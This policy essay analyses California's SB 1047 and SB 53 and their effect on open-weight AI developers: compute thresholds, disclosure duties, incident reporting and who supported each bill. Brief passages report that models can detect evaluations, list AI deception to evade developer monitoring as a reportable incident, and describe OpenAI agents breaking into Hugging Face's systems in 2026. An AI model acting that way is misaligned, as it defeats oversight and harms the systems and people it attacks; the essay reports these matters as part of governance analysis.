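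Another June change removed a test that defenders of open models might have valued. The March text counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", which is close to the marginal-risk test. The staff worried that the law might not cover stabbings by a robot, because its maker could have used a knife instead. They replaced the test with a narrower exemption for publicly accessible information. Mozilla and its co-signatories did not raise the change in August.

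The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill with further amendments on July 2, by nine votes to one, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. By the time Andreessen Horowitz wrote its letter, legislators had based the penalties on the cost of computing power alone. The June text had based them on all of a model's development costs except labour.

The August amendments met many of the remaining objections. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published by the campaign for the bill, they removed the penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would send statements of compliance to the Attorney General instead of certifications to the Frontier Model Division. The final text drops the division and has an existing agency update the thresholds, subject to the Board's approval.

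The most important change for open developers was that they had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance". A court would consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company could meet this standard and still fail to prevent a disaster, which answered much of the complaint about certifying outcomes. But developers still had to assess each year what critical harms their models might cause.

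Several smaller complaints also led to changes:

- The final list of definitions omits the disputed one of open-source models.
- The undefined phrases that EFF had criticised in the definition of a safety incident are gone.
- Safety protocols and audit reports are exempt from public-records requests, which was one of Andreessen Horowitz's concerns.
- Cluster operators could ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's.

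The bill added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning to its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. This was a modest concession at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so the minimum would have begun to matter only once prices had fallen by two thirds. The California Legislature's final text also uses the $10 million figure in its definition of a derivative. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than that, which would exclude almost every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, though this may have been a drafting error. Under either reading, the original developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications.

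The amended bill kept the bar on release, the customer checks and the catch-all for other harms of comparable severity. In an August 19 letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's underlying design.

Mozilla also still had concerns. Its statement, issued as the bill went to the governor, welcomed "many of the positive changes" but warned of serious harm to open-source AI. It named only one provision, the Board's oversight of compute thresholds, which it said lacked statutory requirements for updating them "as AI proves safe". The final text did require annual updates, and it specified that the thresholds should capture models posing a significant risk of critical harm. Mozilla may have meant that nothing required the agency to raise them. It gave the thresholds only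 as an example, so it may have had other objections, but the statement mentions neither derivatives nor certification, which had been central to its letter three weeks earlier. The amendments seem to have partly addressed those two complaints without winning Mozilla over.

### The $100 million threshold and the veto

Supporters' standard answer to the charge that SB 1047 would hurt small developers was that it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* repeats this alongside statements from the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly's staff added that only the legislature could change the cost threshold.

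The $100 million threshold is a good answer to the objection about compliance costs. Andreessen Horowitz called it largely meaningless because several start-ups it funded had raised well over that amount. But a company that has raised $100 million has not necessarily spent it on one model, and one that has can probably afford an auditor. Like other exemptions for small developers, however, the threshold did little for people who depend on large companies to keep publishing their models.

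The R Street coalition also pointed out that, because computing gets cheaper, one company might spend just over $100 million on a model and fall under the law, while a competitor that trained an equally capable model for less six months later would escape it. Because the threshold is based on cost, it protects small developers but also misses some dangerous models.

Newsom (2024) made a related argument in *SB 1047 Veto Message* on September 29. He wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

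Newsom objected that the bill's thresholds left out small models, while Mozilla feared they would come to include small developers. A law based on Newsom's reasoning could have been worse for community labs than SB 1047. Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed these comments while the bill could still be changed.

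Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that there should be clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He did not mention open source, derivatives or the bar on release. The open-source campaign may still have influenced him, but his stated reasons don't show that he vetoed the bill because of it.

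## How did transparency come to be proposed as a basis for agreement?

On October 15, 2024, about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint proposal in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, had been a prominent critic of the bill. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They wrote that they still disagreed about SB 1047. But neither was confident about how capable AI would become, and both thought that outsiders knew too little about what the leading companies were building.

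Their argument gave each side a reason to care. A badly informed public might pass laws that do more harm than good, as opponents of SB 1047 feared, or fail to act when it should, as supporters feared. A company might even build an extremely powerful system that only its own staff and a few senior officials knew about. Ball and Kokotajlo called transparency "lower-downside and more likely to gain widespread support" than other rules, and proposed four measures:

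- A lab would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in the lab's own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it had achieved this, and a federal institute could announce the news without naming the lab.
- Labs would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Labs would publish safety cases, which are arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the argument.
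- The law would protect whistleblowers, starting from the final text of SB 1047, which both authors thought close to ideal.

The measure on safety cases differs from SB 1047 in that a weak safety case would not stop a release. The whistleblower measure is the clearest case of agreement, because in it the two endorse part of the bill they had argued about.

Ball and Kokotajlo left open whether their measures should be laws or voluntary commitments. They did not discuss open-weight models, audits or liability, and neither represented an open-source or digital-rights group. Their article shows that one critic of SB 1047 could accept disclosure, but it does not show that Mozilla or EFF would.

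### The California working group

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Reviewers of the group's draft included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophic risks, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such warnings. The group also received more than 60 public responses, at least a quarter each from companies, academics and civil society.

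Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. They take no position on any particular bill and summarise their approach as "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so policy should use that knowledge, but outsiders need ways to check developers' claims. For example, a company might publish tests showing that its model could not help someone make a pathogen. Independent researchers could repeat the tests, and an employee who knew of a worse result could report it.

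The group wanted more public information about training data, safety practices, security, testing before release and the effects of models in use. It cited an index that scored 14 major developers on transparency in 2024. The developers averaged 47 percent for disclosing risks, 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced those risks, and 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects on the world.

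Bommasani and colleagues warn against confusing openness with transparency. A company can publish a model's weights and say nothing about its training data or safety tests. But developers of open-weight models scored better on average in the index, especially for disclosing how they built their models, so a disclosure law might require less new work from them.

Information about a model's effects is an exception, because open developers cannot see what people do with their copies. The group suggested that the companies hosting models could instead publish periodic reports on downloads or use. Developers would not have to report what they cannot see, but the work would fall to Hugging Face, which belongs to the same open-source community.

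Developers can disclose only what they know, so the group also wanted more testing by outsiders. Many companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, and researchers who break them risk losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith. The group supported this idea, which should appeal to people who value open models because they can be inspected.

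For harm after release, the group proposed an incident reporting system like those for aviation accidents and vaccine reactions. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The list of events should be short at first, because too many reports would hide the important ones. Incident reporting could help people who disagree about which risks are real, since a regulator can ask for reports of deaths or damage without predicting what will cause them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that even mandatory systems miss many events and that reporters need a way to detect them. For open-weight models, that probably makes user reports more important than developer reports.

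The group also recommended protecting whistleblowers, and suggested that legislators consider protecting those who report dangerous conduct even when it isn't illegal. For example, an employee might report that their company released a model in breach of its own safety policy, which may be dangerous but legal.

The report says little about liability. It observes that courts deal with new technologies by default when legislators do not, and that lawsuits exposed what tobacco companies knew about smoking, but only after decades of harm. It also suggests that companies with good, verified safety practices would face fewer lawsuits. But it recommends no standard of liability and does not discuss whether a developer should pay for harm done with a modified model. Transformer noted the omission and called liability the most controversial part of SB 1047, which may be why the group avoided it. The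 report therefore doesn't show whether critics of SB 1047 would accept liability.

Transformer also found it ironic that the recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed. They did match on disclosure, outside checks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. But the group did not recommend SB 1047's bar on release, so it kept many of the provisions that critics had not opposed in their letters.

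There was less agreement about who should have to disclose. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The working group cautioned against using ordinary measures of company size, because a small company can build a powerful model. It also advised against using training computation alone. It was more hopeful about thresholds based on tests of risk or on a model's effects, but thought neither was ready. A risk threshold might cover a community lab that a size threshold would reliably exempt.

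### Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose phishing example EFF used against SB 1047, doubt that controls on models are the best way to reduce risk. Kapoor has since become a senior fellow at Mozilla. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute published in April 2025, the two argue that AI is more like electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies than an impending superintelligence. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, so they support transparency for reasons other than Kokotajlo's fears.

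They also doubt that compromise works for AI policy in general. Restricting open models might help contain a superintelligent system, but it would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave society less able to cope with ordinary misuse. Promoting open models would have the opposite effects. A halfway policy could therefore leave both sides worried. But they call improving transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. They also list incident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal protection for researchers as policies that would help however AI develops.

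Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing, partly on the principle that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so because they found its justification unconvincing and thought the government was exceeding its authority. They think liability suits AI better than rules that depend on identifying risks in advance, but they also see that it is often hard to prove what caused a harm and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage development.

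The Knight Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists transparency, auditing and safe harbours for researchers as areas of agreement between people who share its view and people who don't, and criticises the federal government for still taking no concrete action on them. The essay regards interventions as extraordinary if they act on anticipated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A disclosure statute acts before harm occurs and puts some burden on developers who have hurt nobody, but it leaves them free to release their models, and a legislature has to pass it in the usual way.

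### Why disclosure might suit both sides

People who disagree about a risk can still agree to measure it. Suppose one legislator thinks AI will soon help amateurs make biological weapons and another thinks this is science fiction. They will not agree on a licensing law, but both could learn from a company's test results. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, makes this argument, noting that views on catastrophic risk differ and that disclosure could help policymakers determine whether they need further rules.

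However, the tests have to be informative. The working group reported that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so published results may understate what a model would do in the real world. Testing by outsiders would help only if their tests were better.

Disclosure also avoids the main objection to SB 1047's safety duties, that nobody can promise what strangers will do with published weights. A developer can truthfully report which tests it ran on a model with the safeguards removed, and what the results were. Nobody has to approve the report before release, and the developer does not have to guarantee anything about later versions. Reporting should take fairly little extra work, because companies already produce much of this information for their own use. It would take more for a lab that does no such tests, unless the law only required the lab to disclose that it does none.

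Defenders of open models already believe that public scrutiny makes technology safer, as the signatories of Mozilla's 2023 statement wrote. Ball and Kokotajlo used the same idea when they compared publishing a model's intended principles to publishing source code, which lets outsiders find mistakes. But someone can want access to a model without wanting the state to demand reports about it. A developer that has published its weights, code and data might reasonably feel it has disclosed enough.

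### Objections to disclosure

Some critics may worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Anthropic called its proposal "a practical first step", and evidence that helps policymakers decide whether to regulate further will sometimes persuade them to. Kokotajlo's later work gives this worry some basis. He has discussed a plan called AI 2040 with Lawfare, and the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* considers who should see companies' algorithmic secrets and have real-time access to their data centres. This access would be part of a deal between the United States and China to make AI development safe. Ball could support the 2024 measures without supporting any of this.

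The possibility of stricter rules is a weak reason to oppose disclosure, though. Even a critic of regulation should want to know if a model is dangerous, and evidence that the risk is small would strengthen the critics' case. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who favour restrictions on AI companies to say where they would stop. Supporters of disclosure could answer by saying what results would lead them to propose a ban or a licence.

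By September 2025, industry lobbyists were complaining that disclosure under SB 53 was mere paperwork, according to Transformer. Some scholars worry instead about what they call "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes. The history of tobacco regulation supports their concern. The first American rule, in 1966, required only one line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous", after companies had lobbied against stronger warnings.

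The working group recommended making the information public, setting clear standards for it and planning in advance how officials would use it. It also recommended outside checks, but SB 53, which carried out many of the group's recommendations, lost its audit requirement before it passed. Companies can more easily accept a law that relies mainly on their own accounts of their safety, but they can also more easily satisfy it with documents that lack substance.

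The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure rules may presume the risks they are meant to investigate. If a law makes companies report on bioweapons and loss of control, but not on discrimination or lost jobs, its drafters have already decided which dangers matter most. The working group's main historical examples have a similar bias, because they are tobacco and oil companies that hid harms that turned out to be real. Some commenters on the draft wanted examples of failed policies as well. Bommasani and colleagues reply that they do not attribute those companies' motives to AI developers. They also tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the test that defenders of open models prefer.

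The objection is also a legal one, because the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech. According to the group, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is factual and uncontroversial, and less likely if it is highly subjective. By that standard, requiring developers to publish the results of specified tests is fairly safe, but requiring them to explain how their model could cause a catastrophe is less so, because a developer may sincerely believe that it could not.

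### CalCompute

CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research, offers critics a benefit rather than a milder restriction. EFF, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face praised it in their letters about SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener also included it in SB 53. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, promises free and low-cost computing for start-ups and academic researchers.

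The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that universities cannot afford to do research on the scale of the largest developers. A public computing cluster could help them study and adapt published models, but it would need enormous funding to let them compete at the frontier.

Including CalCompute in a safety bill may win some support but makes that support harder to interpret. A group could back the bill because it wants CalCompute and merely tolerate the disclosure rules. EFF's conditional support for SB 1047 was an extreme case of this.

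So far the benefit is only a plan. SB 53 calls for a 14-member consortium of technical experts and members from universities, labour unions and public-interest groups to design the cluster and, if possible, locate it within the University of California. The consortium's report must estimate the cost and suggest sources of funding, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. But the consortium cannot form until the legislature provides money, which the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group that campaigns for the project, has been lobbying for. The Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for the report and lists no filing date.

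## What does SB 53 require of a developer that releases model weights?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and turned much of the working group's advice on disclosure into law. It has no exemption for open-weight models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Posting weights on Hugging Face fits that definition at least as well as selling access through a website. A developer's obligations depend on how much computation it used and how much money it makes.

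### The two thresholds

The law applies to developers of frontier models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply a model's parameters (another word for its weights) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. For each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Here are two hypothetical models, one on each side of the line:

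- A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is about a third of the threshold, so SB 53 does not apply.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so SB 53 applies.

According to the research group Epoch AI, the smaller model would still pass the threshold of 10^25 operations that the European Union uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

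The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest open-weight models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the estimate. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, a seventeenth of the threshold. A developer can therefore publish a very large model and have no obligations under SB 53. Training on more data increases the number of operations, though, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight language models had roughly tripled every year since 2022.

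The statute also counts the computing used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies after the original training run. If a lab uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it has trained a frontier model, although neither stage would have reached the threshold alone.

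SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from outside AI counts, so a small developer owned by a supermarket chain could qualify.

### What the developer must publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The short version gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers already put most of this in a model card, the description that accompanies a model on a hosting site, and the law accepts a model card as the report. The law does not require the short version to disclose the training data or the amount of computation.

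A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also describe how involved outside evaluators were and what else it did to follow its frontier AI framework.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A common worry about open weights is that a criminal will download a model and use it in a cyberattack. If the criminal closely directed the model, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because of the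 human oversight, even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. This resembles the marginal-risk test, except that a developer cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that an earlier model gave the same instructions.

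Only large frontier developers need the framework, which must cover ten topics. Four concern how the developer handles risk before release: the thresholds for deciding whether a model could be catastrophic, the safeguards, the review before deployment or extensive internal use, and the role of outside assessors. Five concern the company's wider practices: how it uses national and international standards, governs itself internally, updates the framework, responds to safety incidents, and manages risks from models it uses internally. The last topic is the security of model weights. This requirement covers only "unreleased" weights, so a developer doesn't have to secure weights it has published.

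The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but does not set a standard. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it, developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for high cybersecurity risk. SB 53 doesn't prescribe those safeguards, so if the allegation is right, OpenAI broke the law only because it had promised to use them, which gives other companies a reason to promise less.

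Large frontier developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This delay could be a problem with open weights, because a company could relax its framework, release a model's weights the next day and explain the change four weeks later, when nobody could withdraw the model. The transparency report would still have to appear by the release date and summarise how the company had followed its framework, so outsiders might notice the change sooner.

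Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Public safety may be the most important of these grounds for an open-weight model, because a detailed account of how testers removed its safeguards would help independent researchers but also anyone who wanted to remove them.

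### What the developer must report to the state

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Publishing the weights does not make this duty harder to meet, because the duty covers only the company's own use of its models.

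All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
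- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, around 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This was presumably because the attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, although the deception clause might have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group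 of outside investigators instead.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the state. This is useful for open-weight models, since a hosting company or a victim may learn of an incident before the original developer does.

### False statements and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. An open developer that knows anyone can cheaply remove its model's refusals could mislead people by citing those refusals as evidence that the released model is safe.

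In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* (2025), one reader argued that this ban makes silence the safest policy, especially in interviews and blog posts. Others replied that developers have to publish their risk assessments anyway. This is a fair answer for large frontier developers, but smaller ones don't have to publish them, so they could avoid the subject.

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a prohibited statement, and not following the developer's own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for those that ignore their duties, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

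### A start-up, a large company and a stranger

Suppose a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue trains the dense trillion-parameter model and publishes its weights, and someone else downloads and fine-tunes them. The table shows what SB 53 would require of each, and what it would require of a company with $5 billion in revenue if that company had trained the model instead.

| Duty | Start-up ($50 million) | Large company ($5 billion) | Stranger who fine-tunes |
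|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Short version | Full version, with risk assessments | None |
| Frontier AI framework | No | Yes | No |
| Summaries on internal use | No | Yes | No |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on false statements | Yes, about catastrophic risk | Yes, also about its framework | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | No |
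| Penalty in SB 53's disclosure chapter | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

The start-up could satisfy most of its duties with a page of text and an email address, and it would not have to tell anyone whether the model could help make a biological weapon. *More on SB 53*, an essay published in the newsletter Out of Control as the bill neared its final vote in 2025, argues that the revenue threshold is inconsistent with the bill's purpose, because a model does not become safer when a lean start-up trains it. This argument is even stronger for open weights, because the risk after release hardly depends on how much money the developer makes.

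A lab that can pay for more than 10^26 operations can probably afford some tests, which weakens the cost argument for the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and might require further legislation.

### How the law counts a stranger's fine-tuning

If the stranger fine-tunes all trillion parameters on 1 billion tokens, that takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, a 20,000th of the original training. The Out of Control essay concludes that people who fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations under SB 53. A reader disputed this in a comment, noting that the statute counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. On that view, even an hour of fine-tuning would put a hobbyist over the threshold.

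SB 53 defines a frontier model separately from a frontier developer. The stranger's version is probably a frontier model, because the model's total computation includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who trains such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to cross the threshold. The stranger has used only 6 × 10^21 operations, and so is probably not a frontier developer. This interpretation also fits the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Still, the text is less clear than SB 1047, which gave fine-tuners their own threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

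Under the reader's interpretation, a hobbyist would only have to produce the short report and meet a few other light duties. But a bank with $5 billion in revenue that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model to answer customers' questions would become a large frontier developer and need a framework for catastrophic risk. The essay cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, so this reading could extend the law far beyond AI labs.

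The narrower interpretation also has a problem, because companies that build on published weights could develop frontier models without taking on any duties. Suppose one lab publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company uses 2 × 10^25 more to improve it. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computation to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it, even though a single company that did all the work would have to.

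### Why an open developer can comply

SB 53's duties concern the developer's own actions: testing a model, writing and publishing documents, and reporting incidents it discovers. A developer can meet these duties without controlling the copies other people hold. It would need that control if the law required it to shut down every copy or guarantee outcomes.

The enacted law has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among that bill's most controversial provisions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down models they controlled. The legislature later removed that disclosure requirement.

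In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, published in Tech Policy Press, Derek Slater (2026) argues that legal obligations should match what each party knows and controls, and that a law should not broadly require developers to monitor and control what others do with their work. His example is a Californian law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts in which to record an age, so legislators exempted systems whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify them.

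SB 53 mostly meets Slater's standard without such an exemption. A developer must report an incident only after discovering it, and the law does not require anyone to track downloads or watch users. A large frontier developer must describe how it identifies incidents, but it could honestly say that it relies on public reports and messages from users.

SB 53 is easy for open developers to comply with partly because it does not require a model to be safe. A large frontier developer could publish an assessment that found a catastrophic risk and still release the weights, unless its own framework ruled this out. SB 53 relies on public embarrassment, the developer's own promises and other laws to discourage such a release, rather than on a bar like the one in SB 1047.

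### When strangers modify the model

The transparency duty applies to new frontier models and to "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The Out of Control essay's main objection was that the bill did not specify whose modifications would trigger the duty. If a stranger altered a published model, the original developer might have to update its report, even if it did not know about the change or could not find the person responsible. The essay proposed adding a sentence to clarify that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new transparency duties for the original developer.

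The legislature did not add that sentence. The enacted text in AGORA keeps the phrase "substantially modified version" and does not address modifications by third parties. But the problem was probably smaller than the essay suggested. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys the modified version, and it could not meet that deadline if someone else released the version without its knowledge. The natural interpretation is that the duty applies only when the developer itself makes the modified version available to others.

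On this interpretation, the original developer does not have to publish a report when a stranger uploads an altered copy to Hugging Face. It would have to publish one if it offered the altered copy through its own service, but then it would know about the modification and could examine it. Hugging Face would not have to publish a report for hosting the copy, because the requirement applies only to frontier developers. Large frontier developers can reduce the remaining doubt, since their frameworks must explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new report. A framework could specify that only the company's own changes count, although a court would not have to accept this.

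The duty to report incidents creates more serious uncertainty. A frontier developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but the statute doesn't specify whether a copy modified by someone else still counts as the original developer's model. Suppose a terrorist group removes a published model's safeguards and uses its expert-level help to make a biological weapon that kills 60 people. The release of the weights may have materially contributed to the attack, so the original developer would be wise to file a report once it learned of its model's role.

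This downstream duty is mild. The report must include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to pay for the harm or recall the model. A large frontier developer could be fined for failing to report the attack, but SB 53 sets no penalty for releasing the model that made it possible. One more sentence in the statute could settle whether modified copies count.

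### Which open-weight developers does the law reach?

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that in October 2025 outside analysts estimated that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, were trained with more than 10^26 operations. They expected other major labs to exceed that threshold soon. DeepSeek's latest models were below it, although government testers had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

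A company can be a frontier developer because of its closed models and still owe no report on an open one. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b before the law took effect, and the model was almost certainly below the compute threshold in any case. Even if the model used all of its roughly 120 billion parameters for every token, OpenAI would have had to train it on about 140 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, more than ten times the leaked figure for GPT-4's training data. xAI would owe a transparency report if it published the weights of one of its models above the threshold, and would have to include risk assessments if its revenue was high enough.

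It is unclear whether the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This makes it more likely that some of them exceeded the threshold, but capability is a poor guide to computation, because better training methods can achieve the same result with less. SB 53 doesn't limit its definitions to American companies, but the Attorney General would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese lab with no assets in the United States.

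Outsiders may have trouble checking who is covered, since transparency reports need not reveal how much computation a developer used. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them and take input from the open-source community. The legislature would then have to pass any changes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, still lists which companies the rules should cover as one of the choices California faces. More duties may follow, since Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

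Community labs such as EleutherAI train models far below the threshold, and hosts such as Hugging Face have no duties just for distributing other people's models. If such organisations did not object to SB 53, it may be because the law required nothing of them.

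## Who supported SB 53, who opposed it, and who stayed silent?

In spring 2025 SB 53 only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute. Senator Wiener added the disclosure duties on July 8, after the governor's working group had reported. Organisations could register a position on each version, so comparing their positions before and after the change is a rough test of what they objected to. A group that ignored the bill in April and opposed it in July probably objected to disclosure.

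### The lists in April, July and September

| Hearing | Contents of the bill | Support | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| July 16 | The same, plus safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| September 11 | The same, with narrower disclosure duties | 54 | 5 | 4 |

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) compiled the April list. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compiled the July list and printed 56 names in support for the September hearing. Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors, appears three times under slightly different names in each of the July and September lists, but the table counts it once.

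No business group opposed the April version of SB 53, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28. By July 16, six business groups had registered opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce described its July objections as initial views on the new amendments, so it was fairly clearly responding to the disclosure duties rather than raising a long-held objection.

The business groups' letters addressed the July 8 text, so they were not reacting to annual audits, which the committee first proposed on July 16 and which would have started in 2030. Legislators dropped the audits and made other cuts in September, but the number of business groups opposing the bill still rose from six to nine. Some of the nine may not have had time to reconsider.

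Senators also became less united. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final Senate vote, on September 13, as 29 to 8. Only three of the 40 senators had missed the vote in May, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September must have supported the earlier version.

For open-source and digital-rights groups, the experiment produces almost no result, because hardly any of them took a position on any version.

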